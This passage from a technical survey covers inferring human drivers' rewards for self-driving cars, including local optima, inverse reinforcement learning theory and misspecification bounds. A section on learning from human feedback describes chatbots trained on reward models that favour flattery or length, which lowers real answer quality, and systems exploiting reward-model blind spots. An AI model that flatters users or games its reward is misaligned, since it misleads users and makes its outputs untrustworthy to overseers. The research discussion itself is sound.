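A search with small steps that starts at −0.1 moves left, because the gradient there is −0.196, and ends near −0.97. Running it longer only brings it closer to that value. A search that starts at zero moves right and finds the better side. The predicted side therefore depends on a 0.1 difference in the search's starting point, which has nothing to do with the driver. L-BFGS takes larger steps and may jump across the low point, but it is not guaranteed to.

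Khakpour and colleagues start the search with each vehicle driving towards its destination at its desired speed and ignoring the others. They point out that this starting point affects which passing order the game settles on. They accept this because a simulator needs only some plausible way to resolve each conflict. That would not be enough for a car that has to predict how one particular driver will resolve it.

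### Yes-or-no choices

Suppose the self-driving car can leave more room on one side of the obstacle or the other, so that the driver's reward becomes $-(y^2-1)^2 + cy$, where the car controls $c$. The driver's best response is near 1 when $c$ is positive and near −1 when it is negative. The response jumps at $c = 0$, so its derivative with respect to $c$, which the car needs, does not exist there.

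Close to the jump, the derivative exists but is misleading. The Hessian there is about −8 and the cross-derivative is 1, so implicit differentiation gives a slope of about 1/8. Based on this slope, changing $c$ from 0.05 to −0.05 should move the driver's best response by about 0.01. It actually moves by 2, which is the largest effect the car can have on the driver.

If the program starts each search from its previous answer, it will also respond late to the change. A driver it has placed on the right stays there for some time after the left becomes the better side, until $c$ falls below about −1.54 and the right-hand peak disappears.

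Yielding has the same structure. A driver approaching a merge can slow down and arrive after the car, or keep going and arrive before it. Slowing down only a little may be worse than either, because both vehicles would then arrive together. If the rewards in the merge table from the first section change linearly as the gap widens, the driver brakes until the gap is two thirds of the way from narrow to wide, and keeps speed beyond that point. Just past it, a slightly narrower gap would make the driver brake. Gradient search cannot detect this, because a tiny change in the gap does not change the driver's choice.

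*Effective Game-Theoretic Motion Planning via Nested Search* (Engle, Zhitnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows a similar jump in a planner for two cars at a crossroads. The planner selects the equilibrium with the lowest weighted sum of the two cars' costs. If the weight on the first car is at least 0.5, that car crosses first; otherwise it waits.

Modelling the driver as noisily rational would smooth out the jump. At the switching point the driver would brake with probability 0.5, and the probability would fall gradually as the gap widened, so a car that averaged its own reward over both responses would have a gradient to follow. The 2016 controller lacks this gradient because it plans with a single best response. The car must average over outcomes rather than actions, because averaging the actions would predict that a driver equally likely to brake or keep going will brake half as hard, which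 is wrong.

### Fitting the weights to a nearby peak

The controller's designers had already relied on a local view of reward when they fitted the driver's weights. They used a method from Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. It starts from noisy rationality, under which the probability of a recorded action sequence $u$ is

$$P(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u}$$

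where $r(u)$ is the total reward of the sequence. The integral covers every sequence the driver could have chosen, and the work of computing it grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the state. Levine and Koltun avoid this by replacing the reward with a second-order approximation around the demonstration:

$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u - u)^T g + \tfrac{1}{2}(\tilde u - u)^T H (\tilde u - u)$$

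Here $g$ is the gradient and $H$ the Hessian of the total reward with respect to the driver's actions, both taken at the demonstration. The integral now has the form of a bell curve, which has an exact solution, and the logarithm of the probability becomes

$$\log P(u) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, g^T H^{-1} g + \tfrac{1}{2}\log|-H| + \text{constant}$$

The fitting program looks for the weights that make this as large as possible.

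Near a peak, the term with $g$ is zero or negative. Its size is the reward that the driver could still gain by moving to the top of the approximated hill, so this term favours weights that put the peak at the demonstration. The term with the determinant $|-H|$ is larger when the peak is sharper. Without it, the program could reduce the remaining gain to nothing for any driver by shrinking all the weights towards zero, which would flatten the whole landscape.

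The worked example shows how the two terms balance. When the car holds its speed, the human's best response is $h = 1$. If the human's reward is multiplied by an unknown weight $w$, a recorded choice of 1.5 gives $g = -2w$ and $H = -4w$. The log-likelihood is then $-0.5w + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 4w$ plus a constant, which is highest at $w = 1$. For a recorded choice of 1.1, it is highest at $w = 25$. A demonstration closer to the best response therefore produces a larger weight, which models the driver as more reliable.

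The formula uses only the slope and curvature of the reward at the demonstration, so the demonstration needs to be only locally optimal, and a better option far away makes no difference. Levine and Koltun give the example of a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly on a poorly chosen route. They say their approximation assumes that the expert optimises locally instead of planning globally. This assumption comes closer to describing the person than the controller's use of L-BFGS does, but it still concerns only the choice the person ends up making, which a driver could make by habit.

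They tested the method on a simulated navigation task with a known reward, using locally optimal examples produced by optimising from random starting points. Their method recovered a reward that led to the right behaviour, while the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues failed to do so however many examples it was given.

The obstacle example shows why the method tolerates choices that are only locally optimal. Multiplying $f$ by ten makes the driver fairly reliable. Passing at the right-hand peak is then about 55 times as probable as passing at the left-hand one under the exact integral, but only 8% more probable under the local formula. The smaller difference is an advantage if the driver went left without considering the right. But if the driver considered both sides and had a reason to go left, the local formula discards most of the evidence that the reward function is missing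 something. Levine and Koltun acknowledge that other methods can learn more from each example when the examples really are globally optimal.

A correctly learned reward can also give a wrong prediction. Levine and Koltun evaluated the learned rewards by computing globally optimal paths for them, which is a sensible way to check whether a reward is correct. But a model of a person has to predict the path the person takes, and a global planner with the correct reward would predict that the driver who went left would go right. The 2016 controller searches locally, but from its own starting point, so it may not reach the same local optimum as the driver.

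They also fitted rewards to people driving in three styles in a simulator, and compared the resulting paths with other recordings of the same styles. The average speeds were very close for aggressive driving (158.1 km/h for the model and 158.2 for the human), but less so for tailgating (97.5 km/h for the model and 115.3 for the human).

### When the formula breaks down

The logarithm is defined only if the determinant of $-H$ is positive. In the obstacle example, the reward curves upwards between about −0.58 and 0.58, so the formula has no value for a driver recorded at 0.3. With more than one action, the formula can be wrong even when the determinant is positive. If the reward curves upwards in exactly two directions, $-H$ has two negative eigenvalues whose signs cancel in the determinant, so the formula returns a number even though the integral it represents is infinite.

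Whether a demonstration lies in a valley depends on the weights, which are unknown at the start. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature that makes every demonstration look like a peak. They double its weight until the formula works for every demonstration, then gradually reduce it to zero while the program fits the real weights. Reducing it too quickly makes the computation unstable. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) applied the likelihood to German motorway recordings, and 2,302 of 5,581 fits failed at this term.

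The method also needs differentiable features, and Levine and Koltun warn that features with sudden jumps suit it poorly. Traffic has many such features, including red lights and solid lines. Khakpour and colleagues, whose solver also needs gradients and Hessians, replace conditions such as "in the same lane" with bell-shaped curves. The modelled driver's concern then fades gradually even where the real condition is all or nothing.

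### Looking only a short way ahead

A planner can find the best sequence of actions within its horizon and still miss one that would earn more reward over a longer period. Suppose that changing lanes reduces a driver's reward by one unit in each of the first three steps, because other cars are close, and then increases it by half a unit per step through higher speed. Over five steps the lane change loses two units. It breaks even at nine steps and gains half a unit over ten. A five-step planner never starts the manoeuvre, even if it replans, because it finds the same loss every time.

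No choice of starting point would fix this, and different weights may not either. Siebinga and colleagues used a horizon of five video frames (0.2 seconds) and found that their model could not account for drivers who moved into a slow, crowded lane to overtake a truck further ahead.

A longer horizon lets the plan include these manoeuvres but makes the search harder, because the plan contains more numbers and there are more peaks where the search can get stuck. If a driver faces three either-or choices within the horizon, there may be eight separate peaks. Designers could also try to estimate the horizon from behaviour instead of fixing it. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Armstrong and colleagues on inferring how foresighted the players in a game are.

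### Alternatives to a single search

The simplest remedy is to search from several starting points and keep the best result. For the obstacle, one search from a random point between −1.5 and 1.5 ends on the worse side 48% of the time, while the best of five does so less than 3% of the time. Because the driver's search runs inside the car's, using five starting points for each takes about 25 times as much computation. The driver's response still jumps at $c = 0$, since a better search only finds the jump more accurately.

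To check their solutions, Khakpour and colleagues hold the other drivers' plans fixed and optimise each driver's plan again, starting from the solution and from two altered versions of it. They report that their solutions are approximate equilibria by this test. The test can find an improvement that a search from those starting points would reach, but it cannot rule out a better plan that the search could reach only by passing through much worse ones.

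Another approach is to compare a limited set of whole trajectories. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Wu and Lv (2020) doubt that real driving satisfies the assumption of local optimality. Their program generates smooth candidate paths for different intentions, such as keeping or changing lane, at various speeds. It replaces the integral over all possible sequences with a sum over these candidates. In the obstacle example with the reward multiplied by ten, two candidates, one at each peak, would be enough to give passing on the left a probability of about 2%.

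This restores the comparison between distant options that Levine and Koltun's formula leaves out, but it also brings back the difficulty the formula was meant to avoid. If drivers often settle for the nearest acceptable option, the fit will distort the weights to explain why they passed up a better one. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on an assumption about people, although both look like computational shortcuts. The choice of candidates also matters, because the model cannot assign any probability to a manoeuvre that its designers did not include.

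*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) uses Langevin sampling, which adds random noise to each gradient step. The search keeps moving but spends more time where the reward is high. The noise can carry it across a valley of low reward, though crossing a deep one may take very long. The paper tests the method on driving tasks with one and several vehicles, and also offers ordinary optimisation as a more convenient approximation.

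Discrete search chooses between manoeuvres without using gradients. Engle and colleagues argue that optimisation-based methods can get trapped in local minima, and that a local equilibrium may not correspond to any global one. Their planner builds a network of possible vehicle states, in one version a metre apart, and links them by one-second movements that a car could make. It searches the combined movements of all the cars and discards any in which one car could do better by changing only its own path. They prove that it finds the best equilibrium in the network, though it cannot consider paths outside that network.

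Most of the two-car problems took less than five seconds to solve on a laptop, not counting the time to build the network. One three-car problem took 526 seconds. The planner computes a plan once and carries it out, because finding equilibria is still too slow for a car that has to keep replanning.

A car can also plan for more than one equilibrium. *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* (2025) criticises game-based planners that look for a single equilibrium, because the resulting plan can be risky if the other driver has a different one in mind. It points to contingency games, in which the car prepares a plan for each of several possible intentions. *Driving is a Game* (2025) combines prediction and planning through repeated best responses, with probabilities over what the other drivers intend. In the obstacle example, such a car would allow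 for the driver passing on either side until the driver's movement showed which side they had chosen. It would first have to find both peaks and assign a believable probability to each.

Other researchers want better gradients. A *differentiable game solver* computes a solution and how it would change with the drivers' reward weights, so a program can fit the weights to recordings by gradient ascent. Such solvers have existed since at least 2023. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) suggests combining them with reward functions learned from driving data, and calls for tests of whether models settle on realistic equilibria in unfamiliar conditions. Differentiability does not determine which of several equilibria the drivers will choose, and the derivative again does not exist where a small change in a weight reverses who yields.

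Khakpour and colleagues fit their weights without gradients. Their program tries 56 sets of values for each driver, guided by the results so far, and solves the whole game again for each set. For 819 vehicles, this takes about 46,000 solutions, each found by a local search from a single starting point.

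## What theory says about inferring rewards from behaviour

Suppose a program could always find the reward function that best fits a driver's behaviour, without stopping early or getting stuck at a local optimum. A close fit alone would still show little, because for any behaviour there is some reward function that fits it.

### A reward for every driver

In this literature, a *policy* is a rule that gives a person's action in each state, or the probability of each action. If the reward can depend freely on the state and the action, every policy without randomness is optimal for some reward, even the policy of a driver who brakes at every billboard. One such reward is 1 for the action the policy picks in each state and 0 for any other action. An optimal planner with any horizon then follows the policy, because doing so earns the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

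For a noisy driver, the reward for each action can be the logarithm of its probability. A driver who yields to a merging car 80% of the time then has a reward of ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 for yielding and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for going ahead. Noisy rationality turns these numbers back into the original behaviour:

$$P(\text{yield}) = \frac{e^{-0.22}}{e^{-0.22} + e^{-1.61}} \approx 0.8$$

Over several steps, the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability. Sadigh's version of noisy rationality scores whole sequences, so it also reproduces the driver's behaviour. The version that scores single actions can do the same with a different reward. Skalse and Abate (2022) note in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that any policy giving every action a nonzero probability is noisily rational for some reward.

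An unrestricted reward function only restates the probabilities of the recorded choices, so it cannot predict how a driver will respond to a gap in traffic that is missing from the recordings. A model of drivers makes testable predictions only if its designers restrict the reward function by choosing a few features, fixing a planning horizon, or requiring the same function to cover many situations.

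Suppose that, with the chosen features, the reward for yielding minus the reward for going ahead changes linearly with the width of the gap. If drivers yield 80% of the time at six metres and 50% at eight, this difference is 1.39 at six metres and 0 at eight. It must then be −1.39 at ten metres, which means the model predicts that drivers yield 20% of the time there. If they actually yield 60% of the time, no weights on these features can fit all three percentages. An unrestricted reward could fit all three exactly, but it would give no prediction for a gap of twelve metres.

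The planning horizon can rule out behaviour in the same way, as it did for the drivers who moved into a slow lane to overtake a distant truck. Requiring the same reward weights to cover merges, junctions and overtaking restricts the model further. A modeller who drops these restrictions whenever the fit is poor will always find a reward that fits.

### Opposite wishes, same behaviour

A driver who brakes for a merging car may want to avoid a crash and be good at choosing how, but a driver who wanted a crash and always picked the action least likely to cause one would also brake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) build a general argument from cases like this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all the person's biases, so a planner can be very bad at getting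 what the person wants.

Let $p$ be the driver's planner and $R$ the driver's reward, so that $p(R)$ is the observed policy. Define an opposite planner, $-p$, that does with any reward what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

and the two explanations predict the same actions. Watching the driver in more situations cannot separate them, because they agree in every situation. This makes the problem worse than the better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the person's preferences unchanged, and observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can resolve many other ambiguities.

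Behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function. Any reward function fits the behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does on a person's behalf, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible loss.

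When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Some very short programs describe absurd explanations, such as a driver with no preferences who follows a fixed policy, or a driver who looks one step ahead and gets a reward of 1 for each action actually taken. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these contain little else. A believable explanation is longer because it must also specify, for instance, how far the driver misjudges gaps. Simplicity does not separate $R$ from $-R$ either, because the opposite explanation needs only two extra minus signs.

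These results assume a programming language in which basic operations such as negation are short to write. The claim that every believable explanation is long is a conjecture, supported by evidence that people disagree about what is rational and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann could not prove the conjecture without a formal definition of "believable", and finding one would already solve much of the problem.

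A car that only predicts the driver can use either explanation, since both give the same predictions. But a courteous car needs the correct one, because if it used $-R$ as the driver's reward, it would count inconvenience to the driver as a benefit.

Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. For example, few would object to assuming that drivers prefer not to crash, which rules out the possibility that a driver wants a collision.

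Finer distinctions need more specific assumptions. Suppose a driver's discomfort at a distance of $d$ metres is $e^{-(d/10)^2}$, but the driver overestimates every distance by 25%. The driver then behaves exactly like someone who judges distances correctly and whose discomfort is $e^{-(d/8)^2}$. Recordings of merges cannot distinguish the two drivers, but a separate test of the driver's distance judgement could.

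Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues tried learning the behavioural model and the reward in two separate steps in 2019, and concluded that this has significant practical difficulties. Designers of driving software usually assume noisy rationality instead, which fixes the planner and leaves only the reward to infer. This removes the ambiguity, but the assumption may be false.

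### Harmless and harmful errors

Skalse and Abate (2022) work out how wrong the assumed model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They imagine a learner with unlimited data that finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if that model were true. They compare this reward with the true one by two standards. The weaker standard requires both rewards to make the same policies optimal, while the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

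They apply these tests to the three usual behavioural models. One, causal entropy maximisation, assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The weight on the bonus sets how random the behaviour is.

| Assumed model | When the inferred reward has the right optimal policies | When it also ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | Only if the model is exactly right | Not guaranteed even then |
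| Noisy rationality | If the person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Only if the person is noisily rational, with any amount of noise |
| Causal entropy | No simple condition | Only if the person maximises causal entropy, with any weight on randomness |

Assuming noisy rationality is therefore much safer than assuming exact optimality, and the designer does not need to know how noisy people are. But inferring the right optimal policies may not be enough. Suppose a driver yields 80% of the time whenever yielding is better, however much better it is. Yielding is worth three units more than going ahead in one merge and half a unit more in another. A model that assumes noisy rationality infers a difference of 1.39 units in both. It correctly infers that yielding is better in each merge, but a car that had to give the driver the worse outcome in one of them would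 have no reason to choose the merge where the driver loses less.

All three models do badly when the designer is wrong about how much the person discounts the future. A *discount factor* of 0.99 means that a reward loses 1% of its value for every step of delay. Suppose a driver can reach an exit directly, or in two steps through another lane. At a discount factor of 0.99, adding 99 to the reward for entering that lane and subtracting 100 from the reward for leaving it makes no difference overall, since 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0. An observer who assumes this factor will find that the reward fits equally well with or without these changes. But if the driver's true factor is 0.9, the changes add 99 − 0.9 × 100 = 9 to the value of the detour, so the best route can differ between the two rewards. At least one of the rewards is wrong, and the observer cannot tell which.

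Errors about the dynamics have a similar effect. If an action leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, adding 100 to the reward for one outcome and subtracting 100 from the other leaves the average reward unchanged. If the true probabilities are 60% and 40%, the same changes shift the average by 20. Skalse and Abate also show that none of the three models can guarantee the right behaviour once the dynamics change, even if the model describes the person perfectly. For example, a reward learned from driving on dry roads might lead to the wrong behaviour on ice.

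These negative results concern rewards that can take any value for any transition between states. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that some of them may no longer hold when designers restrict the reward. For example, a weighted sum of five driving features cannot include a bonus of 99 for entering one particular lane. But the restriction only helps if the driver's true reward satisfies it, and drivers may care about things the features leave out.

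### How large the error can be

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not always lead to a nearly correct reward, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. They remove the parts of each reward that never affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains to the same length, and take half the distance between the results. Rewards that rank all policies in the same order are at distance 0, and rewards with opposite rankings are at distance 1.

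By this measure, any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of at least 60 degrees between the two scaled rewards. The lane example shows why for the discount factor. If the observer assumes 0.99 and the true factor is 0.989, the added amounts are worth only 0.1, but an unrestricted reward could contain amounts a hundred times larger, which would be worth 10.

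Skalse and Abate also find that a good inference is not guaranteed even when a person's behaviour always stays very close to the assumed model. The problem arises if the model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, as they do under noisy rationality and causal entropy. For example, a driver who prefers yielding by 0.02 units yields 50.5% of the time, and one who prefers going ahead by 0.02 units yields 49.5% of the time. A deviation of one percentage point is therefore enough to make the observer infer the opposite preference.

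That error would hardly matter to the driver, who loses only 0.02 units if the car gets it wrong. It counts as the largest possible error because the distance does not depend on the size of the rewards. Errors from a wrong discount factor are more worrying because they can reverse strong preferences. Skalse and Abate conclude that people should be cautious when using inverse reinforcement learning to find out what someone wants, and should examine the learned rewards carefully. They also note that their analysis covers the worst case and that a more probabilistic one might give milder results.

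### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give both a pessimistic and an optimistic answer to the same question. They represent the reward by a list of numbers $\theta$, such as the weights on the features. The program picks the values $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most probable under the assumed model $\tilde\pi$. The true values are $\theta^*$, and the person's actual policy is $\pi^*$. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error by its *KL divergence* from the person's behaviour, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability of the person's actions to the predicted probability.

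One pessimistic theorem applies when actions are continuous, like steering. For any set of recordings and any assumed model, one can construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible.

In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines whether high or low numbers earn more. The only recorded choice is 1, so the model implies that high numbers earn more. In fact the person prefers low numbers but greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The model describes their behaviour almost perfectly outside that interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely to happen with real drivers, because the drivers' biases would have to fall on exactly the actions that the designers recorded.

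Their optimistic theorem gives a bound on the expected error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side of the bound measures how much the person's behaviour diverges from the model's under the true reward, in the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the bound, so a more accurate human model gives a tighter guarantee about the reward.

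The theorem requires that a single value of $\theta$ fit the person's behaviour best and that both policies be *strongly log-concave*. This means that, as $\theta$ varies, the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least $c$. Roughly, if raising the reward for something makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues show that ordinary planning can violate this condition. In one three-by-three grid, moving up is the best choice when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

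The size of $c$ matters as much as whether it exists. Suppose $\theta$ is the difference in reward between yielding and going ahead. A driver yields 80% of the time, but at the driver's true $\theta$ the model predicts only 70%. The divergence is about 0.026. Fitting the model to the driver overestimates $\theta$ by 0.54, a squared error of 0.29. For a noisily rational model, the curvature is $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability of yielding. If the designers allow only values of $\theta$ that put $P$ between 20% and 80%, $c$ is 0.16 and the bound on the squared error is 0.32, close to the actual 0.29. If they allow probabilities from 1% to 99%, $c$ falls to 0.0099 and the bound rises to 5.2. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the model has to cover drivers who almost always make the same choice.

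With plenty of data, only the assumed model needs to be log-concave for the bound to hold. The fitted values make the data more probable under the model than the true values do, but the gain in average log-probability cannot exceed the model's divergence from the person's behaviour at the true values. The model's curvature then limits how far the fitted values can be from the true ones. Designers can check the curvature of a model they wrote, but not the curvature of a driver's actual choice distribution.

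Hong and colleagues also derive bounds on the divergence for specific biases. If the person has a wrong discount factor or wrong beliefs about the dynamics, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of that mistake, but the constants are very large. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.98, an error of 0.01 in the believed transition probabilities gives a bound of 250. The bounds show that the divergence must vanish as the mistake does, but they are too loose for a designer to judge from them whether a given model is good enough.

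This result is compatible with the finding that a tiny error in the discount factor can ruin the inferred reward, because the two rest on different assumptions. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including ones that differ only by changes that cancel out, like the 99 and the 100 in the lane example. Such changes leave the predicted behaviour the same, so the curvature in their direction is zero and the bound is infinite. Hong and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that one reward fits best and that $c$ is positive. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best fit, and that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition. They also criticise the squared distance, because two rewards with opposite preferences can be very close by this measure if both are small.

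A driving model with five weights comes closer to meeting the conditions set by Hong and colleagues than an unrestricted reward does, as long as no feature duplicates another. If speed error and lost time always rise and fall together in the recordings, many combinations of their weights fit equally well and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether reward errors stay small under biases that people might plausibly have. They used three small grid worlds with a distant goal, a nearer stopping point with a lower reward, and lava. An agent's moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The simulated people either underestimated this risk or cared too little about the future. As the bias grew, both the model's divergence and the reward error increased without sudden jumps.

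The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The program had to infer the pad's location. Some simulated players had wrong beliefs about how powerful the engines were, and others were still learning the game.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated this network as the true human. They then mixed it in varying proportions with a near-optimal player to create a series of human models. The closer a model was to the imitated human, the smaller the error in the inferred location.

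These results make the worst case look less likely, but the test was limited. Each task had only one unknown number, so different weights could not compensate for one another as they can in a driving model. The improved models were also mixtures that already contained the right answer, whereas researchers who correct one bias in a model and leave another in place have no guarantee of moving straight towards the truth. A 2021 study by Chan and colleagues offers some independent support. According to Skalse and Abate, it simulated many biases from psychology and also found large reward errors that shrank as the model improved.

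### Good predictions from a wrong reward

A model can predict behaviour accurately and still be wrong about the reward behind it. *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a February 2017 post by Steinhardt and Evans, describes someone who does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a few small mistakes elsewhere would give it a lower score. Selecting models only for predictive accuracy may therefore favour the wrong explanation. The mistake becomes visible if a shortcut to the goal appears, because the person takes it while the model predicts more boring work.

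Even a model that correctly predicts someone's behaviour in new situations may be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many circumstances. But he may smoke because he is addicted, and a machine meant to help him should not offer him cigarettes.

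They also simulate a procrastinator, Alice, who has nine days to finish a task and leaves it until the last. A fully rational person would start immediately or not at all. After she has waited six days, a model that treats her as rational apart from random noise assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finishes it, the model attributes her behaviour to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly its original value. A model that allows for people who put too much weight on the present never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

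Steinhardt and Evans list other assumptions that can be wrong. If a model assumes that a person who walked to a closed café knew it was closed, the person may seem to have wanted a walk. A model can also be wrong about which actions were available. If software does not register a van blocking the next lane, a driver who stays in lane because of it may seem to have a strong preference for doing so. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman, Shah and Dragan, studies this problem, and Skalse and Abate cite it as showing that the consequences can be catastrophic.

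Missing information matters particularly in traffic. Suppose that drivers fail to notice a merging car 10% of the time, and always brake when they do notice it. A noisily rational model fits this behaviour perfectly with a reward difference of ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in favour of braking. Now suppose a more dangerous merge doubles that reward difference. The model predicts that only 1.2% of drivers will fail to brake, but if the danger does not make the car easier to see, the true figure is still 10%, about eight times the prediction.

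### Learning rewards from human feedback

Companies that train chatbots also infer rewards from people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and the company fits a reward model to their choices, then trains the chatbot further to give answers that score highly. In her talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) argued that the same theory applies. The standard model of these choices, often called the Bradley–Terry model, is noisy rationality with two options.

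Dragan calls the model of people as noisily rational useful but "completely wrong". She presents the results of her work with Hong and Bhatia as both a warning and a reason to improve models of humans. She says log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". This is a judgement, and the experiments on grids and landers are too small to establish it for people comparing long texts.

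The standard model assumes that people compare behaviour by total reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites experiments from 2022 in which people judged short stretches of behaviour. The difference in regret, meaning how far each stretch fell short of the best possible, predicted their choices better than the difference in total reward did. Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck earns 2 units and could not have earned more, while a driver on an open road earns 3 out of a possible 5. The second driver has the higher total, but people who judge by regret prefer the first. A program that assumes they compare totals would infer that being stuck behind a truck is itself rewarding.

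The reward model can also learn the wrong features. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes reward models that give high scores for length, an agreeable tone or flattery because these features correlated with people's choices in the training data. The paper's training method, which discourages such shortcuts, made reward models more accurate on unfamiliar tasks in several benchmarks.

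Further training then makes these errors worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as a mixture,

$$r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$$

where $q$ is how acceptable an answer really is and $s$ is an irrelevant feature that people's choices happened to favour. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a plain answer has $q = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, while a flattering one has $q = 0.6$ and $s = 0.9$. The plain answer scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.75. A chatbot that gave each answer half the time would have an average acceptability of 0.7, and training it to maximise the score would lower this to 0.6. The paper gives its own example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward seemed to predict acceptance well.

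Steinhardt and Evans's distinction applies here too, with the added problem that the system searches for high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats such failures as decision-making under misspecification and examines what a good fit to the preference data guarantees once a system optimises the reward. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that high accuracy on familiar comparisons does not necessarily lead to good behaviour after training, and that combining several reward models helps but leaves blind spots that a system can exploit.

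Some researchers try to rely less on having a correct model of the human. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) propose a method that reaches the right answer with enough data if either the model of people's preferences or the model of the chatbot's original behaviour is correct. The statistical review favours methods that penalise answers whose reward estimates are unreliable, so that the system gains less by exploiting errors in those estimates.

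The 2016 controller has no such penalty for an unreliable human model. It can choose a plan because the model wrongly predicts that the driver will make room. The controller therefore tends to favour plans for which the human model is too optimistic, even if the model is accurate on average.

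## Tests with simulated humans

Experimenters cannot observe a real driver's reward function, so they cannot check an inferred one against it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) point out in *Human irrationality* that asking people for their rewards would not help, because experimenters would have to assume how biases affect the answers. Experimenters also cannot choose which biases a person has.

A simulated driver removes both obstacles. The researchers write the driver's reward function and decide how the driver departs from optimal planning. They then give the car a partly wrong model of the driver and measure how much worse the car performs. Such a test cannot show how real drivers depart from the model. A simulated driver panics only if a researcher wrote a rule for panicking, and the measured drop in performance depends on that rule.

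### Planner-based and learned models

Choudhury, Swamy and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, compared three ways for a car to learn to drive near a person. The planner-based method assumes the driver picks the best response to the car's plan, so the car has to learn only the driver's reward weights. The black-box method assumes nothing about what the driver wants. It trains a neural network to predict the driver's next actions from both vehicles' recent movements and the car's plan. The model-free method uses no human model and learns by trial and error which of the car's actions bring reward.

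The paper exists in two versions with different driving tasks. In the original version, the car starts behind the driver and has to pass. It does best by prompting the driver to make room, so it barely has to leave its lane. When the simulated driver was exactly the planner the method assumed, with the same features, the planner-based car needed the least data and earned the most reward, as expected, since it only had to learn the weights.

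Trained on the same recordings, the network never enabled the car to pass. The recordings showed the driver near a vehicle that followed preset paths, but a car that plans with the network soon creates situations that the recordings do not contain. Alternating between training the network and driving with it improved the results, but they were still worse than those of the planner-based method.

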